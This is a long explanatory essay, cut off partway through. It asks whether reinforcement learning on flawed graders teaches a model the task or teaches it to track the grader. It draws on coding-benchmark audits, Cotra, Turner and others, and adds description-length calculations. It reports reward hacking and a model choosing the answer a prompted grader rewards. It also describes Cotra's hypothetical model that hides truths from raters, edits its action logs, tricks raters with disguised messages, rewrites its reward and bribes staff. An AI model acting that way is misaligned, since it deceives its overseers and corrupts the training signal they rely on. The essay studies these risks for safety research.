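# Whether a policy learns the task with exceptions or learns to track the grader

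## The two policies and how their behavior differs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and changing it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Companies that build large language models use it heavily where a computer can check the result, above all in mathematics and programming. Researchers call the trained model a *policy* when they view it as a rule that turns a situation into an action or an answer. The score is the *reward*, and the *grader* is whatever assigns it: a set of unit tests, a program that compares answers with a key, a second model that predicts human ratings (a reward model), or a person.

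When a grader makes mistakes, a policy can get the reward for them in more than one way. It may do the intended task and keep a set of exceptions for the cases where the grader rewarded some other answer. Or it may have learned to produce whatever the grader rewards, and do the intended task only because the grader usually rewards it. On the training tasks, both policies can give identical answers and get identical scores. Their answers differ later, on a new task or under a new grader, when people may already be relying on the model.

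### Sampling, reward and update

The procedure is easiest to see in programming. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Each task has a snapshot of a software repository, a written issue (a bug report or feature request), and tests, hidden from the model, that come from the code change human developers made to resolve the issue. The model reads the issue and the repository and writes a patch. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

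In one round of training the model writes several patches for the same task, eight of them in the runs of Zhang and colleagues. The grader scores each one. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each patch with the rest of its group. In the simplest form, patch *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives an advantage

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the group),

and common versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight patches pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing patches have an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The update then shifts the model's weights to make the first kind of patch more probable and the second kind less so. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task leaves the weights alone.

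This calculation doesn't include what the author of the issue wanted, so a reward of 1 given by mistake enters the update in the same way as a correct one.

### Grader errors

A grader error is a reward that doesn't match whether the policy did the intended task. In a *false positive*, the grader rewards a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found one in a task from the data library pandas, where a patch passed every original test even though it ignored an argument called `into`. A short script that used the argument exposed the fault. In a *false negative*, the grader rejects a good answer. One of their cases comes from the tool DVC, where a test relies on a private method and a private flag that aren't mentioned in the issue. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail the test because they had no way to know which names it required.

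*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A task is therefore invalid if its tests reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. In the worst invalid tasks, the instruction and the tests contradict each other. In one that Dan and colleagues discarded, a function takes an `Element` according to the instruction, but the test calls it with a `Document`.

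It also matters whether an error has a pattern. Neither the task nor the grader predicts a *random* error, such as a test that occasionally fails because a machine is slow. A *systematic* error has a regular cause, such as a faulty template behind many tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on flawed code tests, describes natural false positives as persistent and tied to particular tasks. The same wrong program passes each time the task recurs, which gives a policy a stable pattern to learn.

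### How common the errors are

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 drew attention to the scale of the problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a benchmark of 500 problems that engineers had already screened by hand. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix need not share; one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that was not in the description.

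That 59.4% is the error rate of the sample, not of the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these problems because models often failed on them, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. Even if every problem outside the sample were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, would be flawed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, examined the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Of its 731 public tasks, an automated pipeline with a researcher's final judgment marked 200 as broken and human reviewers marked 249. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Most of the defects were tests that reject correct solutions. Tests that pass an incomplete fix were the main issue in 4.1% of the benchmark by the pipeline's count and 9.4% by the reviewers'. Dan and colleagues later revised the same benchmark and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks,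 though about half of the 480 had defects in the grading setup or the container rather than in what the task asked for.

Both benchmarks are test sets, so their errors distort published scores, but a policy learns from those errors only if somebody trains on the tasks. Published figures for training sets are fewer and newer, and no more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues had two language models from different companies judge the individual checks in SWE-Gym's tests, and counted a false negative only when the tests rejected an alternative fix that the auditors had run. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. On the audited tasks kept for training, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were false positives. The 26.1% figure is probably low, because the rule caught only patches that broke existing behavior and left another 37.3% undetermined. The 55% figure depends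 on the two models' judgment of what counts as a reasonable reading of an issue. Two of the researchers checked 105 items by hand and mostly agreed.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write wrong patches on purpose. In R2E-Gym, another training environment, a wrong patch passed on 4 of 16 usable tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with more attempts per task, one passed on 14 of 49. The samples are small, and what a determined attacker can find may differ a good deal from what a policy happens to find in training.

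A flawed task doesn't affect the policy when its tests reject every patch the model can write, because all the rewards are zero. Zhang and colleagues traced the flawed tasks through training and found that the ones their base model sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the set and supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the weights.

### Four policies for 10,000 tasks

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 10,000 coding tasks. In 9,800 of them, the tests accept the correct answers and no others. In the remaining 200, the tests accept only a wrong answer. Each of these 200 tasks is to list the records between two dates, oldest first, including the last day, but the tests all come from one faulty template that requires the last day to be left out. The numbers are invented but not extreme. Dan and colleagues counted 15 tasks out of 731, about 2%, whose main defect was a contradiction between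 the instruction and the tests.

Suppose also that the model is able enough to solve all 10,000 tasks, so that its score depends only on which answer it gives.

A *task-only policy* does the intended task everywhere. It includes the last day because the instruction asks for it, and it earns 9,800 of 10,000 rewards (98%).

A *task-plus-exceptions policy* does the intended task except on particular cases, which it stores one by one. For example, it might store the specific tasks on which to leave off the last day. With *k* stored cases it scores (9,800 + *k*)/10,000, which reaches 100% when *k* is 200. Each stored case takes up some of the model's capacity, and any argument from simplicity has to count those bits. A stored case also raises the score only if the same task appears again. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, training went through each set of tasks two and a half times.

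An *error-rule policy* does the intended task and adds one compact rule for the systematic error, here "in date-range tasks, drop the last day". This policy earns all 200 rewards without any concept of tests or graders. The rule must depend on a feature of the task, so no such rule exists for random errors. If some of the 9,800 sound tasks also concern date ranges, the rule must use a feature that distinguishes the 200 from them, or the policy's losses on the sound tasks will offset its gains.

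A *grader-tracking policy* chooses the output it predicts the grader will reward. On 9,800 tasks, it predicts that the grader will reward the right answer, so it gives that answer. On the other 200, it predicts that the tests will reward output without the last day, so it removes that day. This policy can also reach 100%, but only if it correctly predicts tests it never sees. Where an error in the tests has no pattern, it must memorize the case, as the other policy must, but as a fact about the grader rather than an exception to the task.

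Three further trials show how the two policies differ. In the first, the model gets the 200 mis-graded tasks, reworded without changing the request. In the second, it gets new date-range tasks with tests from the same faulty template. In the third, it gets new date-range tasks with a notice in the prompt that a new grader now rewards lists that include the last day and put the *newest* record first. The user still asks for the oldest first.

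| Policy | Clean training tasks | Mis-graded training tasks | The same mis-graded tasks, reworded | New tasks with the same kind of error | New tasks under a newly described grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | Right answer | Right answer, no reward | Right answer | Right answer | Last day included, oldest first |
| Task-plus-exceptions | Right answer | Stored wrong answer, rewarded | Wrong answer if the stored case still matches, otherwise right answer | Right answer | Last day included, oldest first |
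| Error-rule | Right answer | Wrong answer, rewarded | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Last day missing, oldest first |
| Grader-tracking | Right answer | Wrong answer, rewarded | Wrong answer, if it expects the same tests | Wrong answer, if it can foresee the error | Last day included, newest first |

The question is which row describes a trained model. Training scores measure only the behavior in the first two columns, where the last three policies behave identically. Rewording a task is a weak test, because a network may have stored an exception by the task's meaning rather than its exact words, and would then still give the wrong answer. New tasks with the same error are a better test, because a policy that has only stored individual cases has none that applies. But a wrong answer on the new tasks does not establish that the model is tracking the grader, since the error-rule policy gives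 the same answer without doing so. A report that an exploit "generalized" to new tasks is therefore not enough to tell these two policies apart.

The error-rule and grader-tracking policies behave differently in the last column. The error-rule policy keeps dropping the last day after the grader stops rewarding it, whereas the grader-tracking policy changes its behavior at once and even adopts a convention that the user has ruled out. A *held-out error*, a different kind of error that was absent from training, can also distinguish them. If new tests wrongly require totals to be rounded down, and the prompt hints at this, only the grader-tracking policy has any reason to round down.

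### Reward-seeking and exploit habits

The grader-tracking policy is one instance of a broader disposition called reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines this as the extent to which a model has some internal representation of its grader and its beliefs about what earns reward influence its behavior. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a later evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

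A policy can earn high reward, or cheat, without being a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues exclude the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled and crashed into targets for points and never finished the race, since nothing suggests that it had any notion of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip". Such a model may have learned this as a fixed habit that it applies without considering the reward process, which would make it an error-rule policy. If told that skipped tests now count as failures, a model acting purely from habit would keep skipping them, while a reward-seeker would stop. A reward-seeker may also never cheat if all its graders are sound, and may then look exactly like a model that cares about the task.

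A transcript from a late checkpoint of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, shows what reward-seeking can look like. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. A habit acquired in training would not easily explain this, since the information about what the grader rewarded was in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts by hand, so the example shows that the behavior occurs but not how often.

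*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that current discussions of reward hacking often conflate the behavior with its motive. The same cheating could come from reward-seeking, from a wish for the work to look successful, or from a mix of smaller motives. An exploit habit is likely to stay confined to situations similar to those that produced it, and a developer who repairs the faulty tests and retrains has a fair chance of removing it. Reward-seeking can show up wherever the model thinks a grader is present, and where the model thinks there is none, it no longer has the incentive that kept its behavior in line.

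A real model may not match any single row of the table. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which they measure by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They also treat it as varying with the setting. For example, a model might rely on rough rules about what pleases users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. They acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary between reward-seeking and merely scoring high, because situational awareness comes in degrees and models may represent "grader" or "reward" in different ways. After training on the 10,000 tasks, a model could drop the last day out of habit in most date-range tasks, use stored answers for a few it saw repeatedly, and think about the tests only when the prompt mentions them. An experimenter studying such a model has to determine how much it follows each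 policy, and on which tasks.

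## Why grader errors seem to favor a policy that tracks the grader

Several AI safety researchers have argued that mistakes in the reward push a model toward the grader and away from the task. In outline:

1. The grader sometimes rewards an answer that fails the intended task, or rejects an answer that does it.
2. A policy that predicts these errors earns more reward than a policy that ignores them.
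3. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward.
4. Therefore, training favors a policy that predicts the grader.

The premises are a good reason to doubt that training will produce a task-only policy, but a much weaker reason to expect one that tracks the grader, because other policies can get the same reward.

### Where the argument comes from

In an early version of this argument, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) imagines a developer who trains one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. For the question answering, the developer picks questions that people can answer reliably and trains the AI on their answers. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the AI's answers are from the given ones, so a low loss plays the same role as a high reward.

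The developer hopes that the AI will learn to honestly report what it believes, which Christiano calls the *intended policy*. The AI could instead learn the *instrumental policy*, which answers well only because good answers keep the loss low. One form predicts what a person would say. It does well on the training questions but badly on questions that no person could have answered alone.

Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. If the training answers contain predictable errors, this policy can reach a lower loss than honesty by reproducing them. And an AI that already predicts people for its main job can reuse that machinery, which affects how simple each policy is. He was fairly optimistic that some method could deal with both problems. One remedy, raised in the discussion of a companion post, *A problem and three ideas*, is to compare pairs of answers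 and judge only when the comparison is a "slam dunk". This addresses premise 1, because the instrumental policy gains nothing if the developer gives no signal wherever people might be wrong.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" (item 20). The best explanation of their ratings therefore also predicts their mistakes. Premise 2 depends on this regularity, because no policy can predict a random error.

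Some graders do have errors of this kind. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) studies consistent, undesirable preferences in reward models. A language model looks at sampled answers with their rewards and proposes biases in plain words. The researchers then measure how strongly the reward model favors each one, and another language model suggests variations. Almost by definition, any bias this method finds can be described compactly. The method can't show what share of a grader's errors are like that, because it would miss errors that nobody can put into words.

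In item 20, Yudkowsky says that people die if an AI perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes the rewards they assign. He doesn't say that training produces such an AI, and in item 16 of the same list he says that training hard on an exact loss doesn't create a system that keeps pursuing that loss in new environments. His example is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making them pursue it. So item 20 supports the first two premises, but item 16 counts against inferring from a policy's high score that the policy aims at the score.

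*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) gives the fullest version of this argument. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. She expects Alex to understand its own training very well, including the psychology of the people who score it, and compares it to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades. Such a model can *play the training game*, which means making its behavior look as good as possible to the researchers and knowingly departing from what they want whenever that earns more reward.

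When raters hold a false belief, a model gets more reward for agreeing with them than for correcting them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have gotten more reward by hiding this. Alex could also make Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day but less resilient to rare shortages, and raters would notice only the efficiency.

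On her account, honesty can earn as much reward as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would earn more. More thoughtful raters and extra safety tests remove some of these situations, but she expects others to remain because Alex will know things that its raters don't. If none remained, the two strategies would earn the same reward, and she says it would be unclear which one Alex would develop. She leans toward expecting the training game even then, but does not defend this view in the essay.

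Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would have a complicated mix of motives other than wanting reward for its own sake, and would seek reward in training because that serves them. With those motives, Alex would still be a grader-tracking policy.

### How much reward is at stake

Let *e* be the share of training tasks on which an error is open to the policy: the grader would reward some bad answer that the policy could give, or would reject a good one. On all the other tasks, an answer earns the reward exactly when it does the intended task. A policy that predicts the grader has no advantage there over an equally able policy that simply tries to do the task. If each task pays between 0 and 1, then

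(average reward of the grader-tracking policy) − (average reward of the task-only policy) ≤ *e*.

In the example of the 10,000 tasks, *e* is 0.02 and the gap is equally large, at two percentage points (100% against 98%). The gap is often smaller than *e*. If faulty tests accept both a right and a wrong answer, a task-only policy that can solve the task loses no reward. If the tests reject everything the model can write, no policy earns any reward. The task-only policy falls behind when the tests reject its right answer and accept a wrong one, or when the task is too hard for it and a wrong answer would pass. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of SWE-Gym tasks have tests that reject some correct fixes. This does not mean that a task-only policy loses 55 points of reward, because many of those tests may still accept a correct fix written in the expected way.

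The bound is less reassuring if the policy can interfere with the grader. In the *Appendices* (2022) to her essay, Cotra adds security holes to the sources of misplaced reward. Alex might edit the log of its actions before the raters read it. It might send them a message, disguised as routine instructions, telling them to press "thumbs up" as an attention check. It might alter the software to record a "thumbs down" as a "thumbs up", or bribe an employee to change its scores.

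A hole of this kind can be open on every task, however carefully the developer wrote the tests. In that case, *e* is 1 and the bound rules out nothing. The model could then gain all the reward it would miss by doing the tasks honestly. If it can solve 60% of them, it would gain 40 points by rewriting its own scores.

Cotra calls this more speculative than playing on raters' biases, and she is unsure whether or how often it would happen in training. People would see it as a blatant violation and might replace the reward with a large penalty once they found out. Opportunities may also be rare, or harder to exploit than those for ordinary persuasion. She includes the possibility partly because one successful attempt would strengthen whatever led the model to try it.

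Her argument depends on how much more reward the training game earns than honesty. Some people she spoke to think that telling the truth is simpler for a network than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. She grants that an effect like this could possibly lead training to favor honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward, though she calls that far from certain. She expects training to favor the training game anyway, because people have so many blind spots that the difference in reward will probably be large. The argument as usually stated doesn't distinguish a developer whose errors lower an honest model's reward by a tenth of a point from one whose errors lower it by twenty points.

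### Other policies that earn as much

Even if the gap is large enough for training to move the model away from the task-only policy, the argument does not yet establish which policy the model will move to. In the example, the errors lower the task-only policy's score by two points, but they create no difference in score among the task-plus-exceptions, error-rule and grader-tracking policies.

The tie is visible in a single update. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one of the mis-graded tasks, and only the one that leaves out the last day passes. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 whether the model left out the day by mistake, out of a habit with date ranges, or because it guessed what the tests would check.

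The regularity that Yudkowsky stresses favors both the error-rule policy and the grader-tracking policy over one that stores cases one by one, so it doesn't break the tie between them. If people can describe an error compactly, a compact rule can capture it with fewer facts than a list of cases, and a policy can follow that rule without representing a rater.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a discussion of item 20 between two alignment researchers, shows how easily the tie is overlooked. Wentworth supposes that an AI has one concept of human happiness and another of the process that produces its ratings. He expects the AI to end up aimed at the ratings, because wherever happiness and ratings differ in training, an AI that pursues high ratings gets higher ratings than one that pursues happiness. If the raters were all-knowing, the two would never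 differ in training, and he says that other factors, such as a preference for simple rules, would then help determine which one the AI pursues.

Wentworth's comparison leaves out a third candidate, an AI that pursues happiness but has also picked up a few habits that please its raters. On the training data, this AI can earn as much reward as the one that pursues ratings. Tyre offers a way to state Wentworth's point in terms of evidence: every reward fits "conform to the rating process" at least as well as it fits the plain lesson that the reward seems to teach. That is true, but every reward fits "the plain lesson, plus these exceptions" as well as it fits "conform to the rating process".

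A policy that tracks the grader could also have any of several motives. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines a family of motives that could lead a model to behave as training favors, and argues that there is no special reason to single out reward-seeking. One model might seek reward over the whole of the current training episode, and another the return on each single action. Even firm evidence that a model was reasoning about its training would therefore not settle exactly what it was after.

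The best answer to the tie is that training may not be a fixed list of tasks. If the next faulty template concerns rounding, neither stored exceptions nor a rule about date ranges earns anything, but a policy that can predict what the new tests will check gets the reward the first time it meets them. The grader-tracking policy therefore earns more reward if new kinds of error keep arriving, and Cotra's remark that Alex would do best to stay on the lookout for such situations seems to describe this case. This argument depends on the training data, and it doesn't apply if a developer's errors all come from one bad template, because the model then has no new kinds of error to look out for.

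### Whether reward becomes the model's aim

Turner objects to the last step more directly. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner strongly disagrees with the many people who expect very capable policies to be reward optimizers.

His reason is that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to an action, which doesn't require the model to represent the reward or care about it. An agent that earns reward for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent the place in a computer's memory where the reward is recorded. Turner, too, cites evolution, which selected for one thing and produced creatures that pursue others. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient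 methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards of its attempts and don't learn a separate model of the environment. GRPO, the algorithm used in the coding runs described earlier, is one of these methods.

Critics replied that if a policy earns higher reward, that is itself a strong reason to expect training to find it. Once a model understands its situation well, they argued, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. Turner had also argued that a policy might never try the actions that would teach it to value reward. The critics answered that a policy could go through training without meeting a case where the reward and the task differ if the reward tracked the task perfectly. But ordinary graders make errors, so the policy meets such cases all the time, without any unusual exploration.

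Turner replied that selecting for something doesn't in general produce an agent that pursues it, so the selection argument is too weak to settle the matter by itself. He seems to be right about that narrow point. The critics compare a policy that aims at reward with one that aims at the task, but the error-rule policy does neither. It collects the mistaken rewards out of habit, which is the kind of result we would expect from Turner's account. But his account doesn't rule out a reward optimizer. Turner's essay comes close to claiming that training will not produce one, which is much harder to defend than the claim that it need not.

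Part of this dispute is about timing. Tyre doubts that a model clearly understands the rating process early in training, and suggests that its first motives would be cruder, along the lines of "don't hurt the humans", and might persist after it learned how the ratings work. Cotra considers a similar idea, that a model could learn an aversion to clever tricks while it is still too weak to get away with them, as children learn not to steal. She answers that the comparison with a child is misleading because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning starts, possibly including many papers about reinforcement learning, and may adopt a policy of maximizing reward almost at once.

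Wentworth's case for a single aim also rests on his view that an AI is general roughly to the extent that it plans toward things it has concepts of, rather than relying on built-in urges. Tyre wasn't persuaded, because GPT-4 seemed to him fairly general and he guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping heuristics. If he is right about the systems companies actually train, a habit such as dropping the last day can be one of thousands, with no overall aim behind it.

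### The maze agent

Turner's second objection concerns how reward and *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others, work together. He says people often talk as if reward first removes every policy that scores below the maximum, and inductive bias then chooses among the rest.

Turner's counterexample is a network that steers a mouse through a maze toward cheese. In one version of the training, the cheese was always in the top-right square, and the network learned to go there, which earned full reward. In another version, the cheese appeared at random somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block, so going to the corner often missed it. Turner argues that if reward had strict priority, this training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. The actual mouse didn't reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. He concludes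 that the network had learned several goals that take over in different situations, and that some of them would not earn full reward on their own.

A mouse that heads for the top-right block and turns toward any cheese nearby could do as well on the training mazes as a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere. The two differ only when the cheese lies elsewhere, which never happened in training. They may therefore have tied, with inductive bias deciding in favor of the mixture. This makes the example weaker than it first appears, though it does support including the mixture among the candidates. "Do the task, but drop the last day in date-range problems" is a mixture in the same sense, because it earns full reward on the 10,000 tasks only when both halves are combined.

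One reply to Turner was that hardly anyone holds the view he attacks. If reward always outweighed inductive bias, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized every training case, and nobody predicts that. This reply also weakens the argument from grader errors. If inductive bias can outweigh some reward, premise 3 is a tendency rather than a law, and a task-only policy might survive when *e* is small. Experiments can measure how often networks learn the right rule and leave wrong labels unfitted.

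### What each side would have to show

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and the audits support it for coding tasks. Premise 2 holds only where the model can predict the grader's errors. Many models could guess a rater's political leanings from a few lines of conversation, but they would have no clue that a hidden test leaves out the last day of a range until they had received some rewards from it. Premise 3 requires the policy to produce the wrongly rewarded answer at least occasionally, because training cannot reward an answer the policy never gives.

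To support the view that policies learn to track the grader, researchers would need to find a model whose choices change with its beliefs about the grader, or training data with errors too varied for separate rules to cover. Evidence for habits would have to come from models that receive mistaken rewards in training and then ignore a new kind of error, even when the prompt contains enough information to predict it.

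Cotra describes the disagreement similarly. She says she could change her mind if she saw stronger arguments that a model would carry habits, rather than goals, from training into deployment, or experiments in which researchers correctly predict how a trained model will depart from what its reward favored. Both sides also appeal to simplicity. The optimists Cotra answers think honesty is the simpler policy to learn, while Christiano worries that predicting people may be simpler for an AI that already does so.

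## Which policy has the shorter description

Three of the four policies for the 10,000 tasks can earn every reward, so reward alone can't distinguish them. Simplicity might, but comparing the policies that way requires a measure of complexity. The usual one is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the policy down in an agreed language. Storing exceptions takes fewer bits than modeling the grader when errors are few, and a compact rule for a regular error often takes fewer than either.

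### A rule plus its exceptions

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as compression. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) explains it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the inputs, and Alice has to send Bob the labels. In the coding example, the inputs are the 10,000 tasks and the labels are the answers that earn reward. Alice could send every answer in full, but if most answers follow a rule, she saves bits by sending the rule and the answers that don't follow it.

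This scheme is a *two-part code*. Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, gives its length as

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits that describe a hypothesis *H*, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number that describe the data *D* once Bob has the hypothesis. The best hypothesis has the smallest sum. A very simple one leaves Alice with many answers to spell out, and a very elaborate one costs more bits than it saves. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied the idea to decision trees, which classify a case by a series of questions.

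If the hypothesis is "do the intended task", it gives 9,800 of the rewarded answers, and Alice sends the other 200 as a list of corrections. A task-only policy is the hypothesis alone, while a task-plus-exceptions policy also contains the list. Alice sends the same bits in both cases, so MDL gives no reason to expect a network to store the exceptions rather than leave them unlearned. Whether it stores them depends on how readily networks memorize.

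The length of the list is easy to work out. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *k* the number of exceptions, and *c* the number of bits that state each rewarded wrong answer. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* tasks out of *N*, so it takes log₂ C(*N*, *k*) bits to say which tasks are the exceptions. (Alice also has to send *k* itself, but that takes only about 13 bits.) Hence

cost of task-plus-exceptions = *L*(task) + log₂ C(*N*, *k*) + *k*·*c*.

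For the grader-tracking policy,

cost of grader tracking = *L*(task) + *D* + (bits for errors that the grader model can't predict).

From here on, *D* stands for the bits that describe the grader and the rule of producing whatever it rewards. *L*(task) appears in both lines because most tests are sound, and passing a sound test requires working code.

### The calculation for 10,000 tasks

With *N* = 10,000 and *k* = 200, marking the exceptions takes about 1,410 bits, or seven bits each. If *c* is 10, the wrong answers add 2,000 bits, for a total of about 3,410. The value of *c* is an assumption. Ten bits are enough to pick one wrong answer out of about a thousand candidates.

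Suppose also that *D* is 5,000 bits and that the grader model predicts every error. Grader tracking then takes 1,590 more bits than the list. But each new error lengthens the list and leaves *D* unchanged, so grader tracking is shorter once there are more than about 304 errors, or 3% of the tasks.

The number of errors at which grader tracking becomes the shorter description depends heavily on both assumed numbers. The table gives that error count for 10,000 tasks.

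| Bits to describe the grader (*D*) | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 130 | about 53 | about 20 |
| 5,000 | about 1,100 | about 304 | about 104 |

A *c* of zero fits tasks with only one possible wrong answer, such as yes-or-no questions. A *c* of 40 might fit tasks where the tests require an arbitrary string. Anyone who claims that grader tracking is simpler, or more complicated, is assuming roughly where a real training run falls in this table.

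The list of exceptions also grows with the amount of training data, reaching about 341,000 bits for a million tasks at the same 2% error rate. *D* doesn't grow if the same grader marks all the tasks and its errors follow the same patterns. More data from one grader therefore favors any compact description of its errors over a list, but that description need not involve the idea of a grader.

### Random errors, regular errors and many kinds of error

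The instruction "produce what the grader rewards" is only a few words long, but it doesn't specify where the grader errs. The policy has to store that information or work it out from other facts, which also take up bits. Its full description is therefore not necessarily shorter than a list of 200 corrections.

A model of the grader can't predict random errors, so both policies need the same number of bits to memorize them. If all 200 errors were random, the grader-tracking policy would need the whole 3,410-bit list plus its 5,000-bit model of the grader. If 150 were predictable and 50 random, it would need about 950 bits for the random ones, which is 2,460 fewer than the full list, so grader tracking would be shorter only if *D* were below 2,460. If the grader model predicts errors where there are none, the description gets longer because the policy also has to store corrections.

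The errors in the running example are regular because they all come from one faulty template. Let's also assume that the rule "in date-range tasks, drop the last day" takes 50 bits to state. Beyond the bits needed to describe the task itself, the error-rule policy then needs 50 bits, compared with 3,410 for the list and 5,000 for grader tracking. The rule takes the same 50 bits whether the template produces 304 errors or 3,000.

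An imperfect rule can still shorten the description. Suppose the training set contains 400 date-range tasks, and nothing visible separates the 200 with faulty tests from the 200 with sound ones. The policy can keep its rule and also store which 200 it applies to, which takes about 395 bits, far less than the 1,410 bits it takes to pick the same 200 tasks out of all 10,000.

Grader tracking has the shorter description when there are many unrelated kinds of error. At 50 bits for each kind, the error rules together are longer than a 5,000-bit model of the grader once there are more than 100 kinds. This holds only if one model of the grader predicts all of them. A single false belief held by a rater might meet that condition, because it can lead to wrong ratings on hundreds of questions that have little else in common. But if a hundred different contractors each wrote a faulty template, no short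 fact about the grader would imply all the errors, and the model would have to list them one by one. Grader tracking would then have the longer description, because it would include the error rules as well as the rest of the grader model.

The audited coding tasks include both sorts of error. A policy could guess from general knowledge that the pandas tests would miss an ignored argument, since programmers often don't test unusual arguments. The private names that the DVC test required aren't general knowledge, so a policy could learn them only from the rewards or from having seen the developers' code.

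### How pretraining changes the sums

Description length depends on the language of the description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), a paper on MDL for transformers (the type of network behind current language models), stresses the freedom in designing a two-part code. The prior over a network's weights, meaning the probability assigned to each setting before any data arrive, determines how many bits it takes to describe each setting, and therefore which solutions count as simple. Some codes are *universal*, meaning they do as well as any other two-part code up to an additive constant, whatever the data. That constant hardly matters on a very large data set, but it could easily reverse the result of a comparison between 3,410 and 5,000 bits.

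Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, changes the language in which policies are described. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model already has concepts of date ranges, bug reports, hidden tests and people who give ratings. The relevant length is then the number of bits needed to specify a policy *given the pretrained model*, and pointing to a concept the model already has takes far fewer bits than defining it from nothing.

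Pretraining lowers *D*, but that alone doesn't show that it favors grader tracking, because it also lowers *L*(task) and shortens error rules. For example, "off by one at the end of a range" takes fewer bits to describe after pretraining because it is a familiar mistake in programming. Suppose pretraining lowers *D* from 5,000 bits to 300 and changes nothing else. Grader tracking then has a shorter description than the list of exceptions at 15 errors, and a shorter one than 50-bit rules once there are seven kinds of error. If each rule also shrinks from 50 bits to 10, grader tracking is shorter only when there are more than 30 kinds.

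*D* also has a lower limit. Pretraining can teach a model what unit tests are like in general, but it can't teach that one template in a private training set drops the last day. The model has to learn such facts from its rewards, whichever policy it ends up with.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano worried that an AI could reuse its machinery for predicting people. Readers had different intuitions about which policy is simpler. One commenter finds it intuitive that trying to answer well is simpler than predicting a person. Another points out that a question usually has many correct answers in different words. A model trained to reproduce the exact text a person would write therefore needs to understand how that person thinks, even if all the training answers are true. This pressure to model the person is weaker in coding tasks, where tests usually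 accept any code that works, but it returns when the tests require a particular name.

### Hubinger's honest and mimicry embeddings

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, examines what a model can reuse. He imagines a model that answers questions in three stages. A world model turns the input into basic statements about the situation, a deduction step draws conclusions from them, and a final function turns the conclusions into an answer in ordinary language.

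He compares two versions of the last function. The *honest embedding*, *f*⁺, translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer among the conclusions and translates it back. The *mimicry embedding*, *f*⁻, finds a conclusion about what a human would say if asked the question, and repeats it. It can pass the question to a simulated person as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

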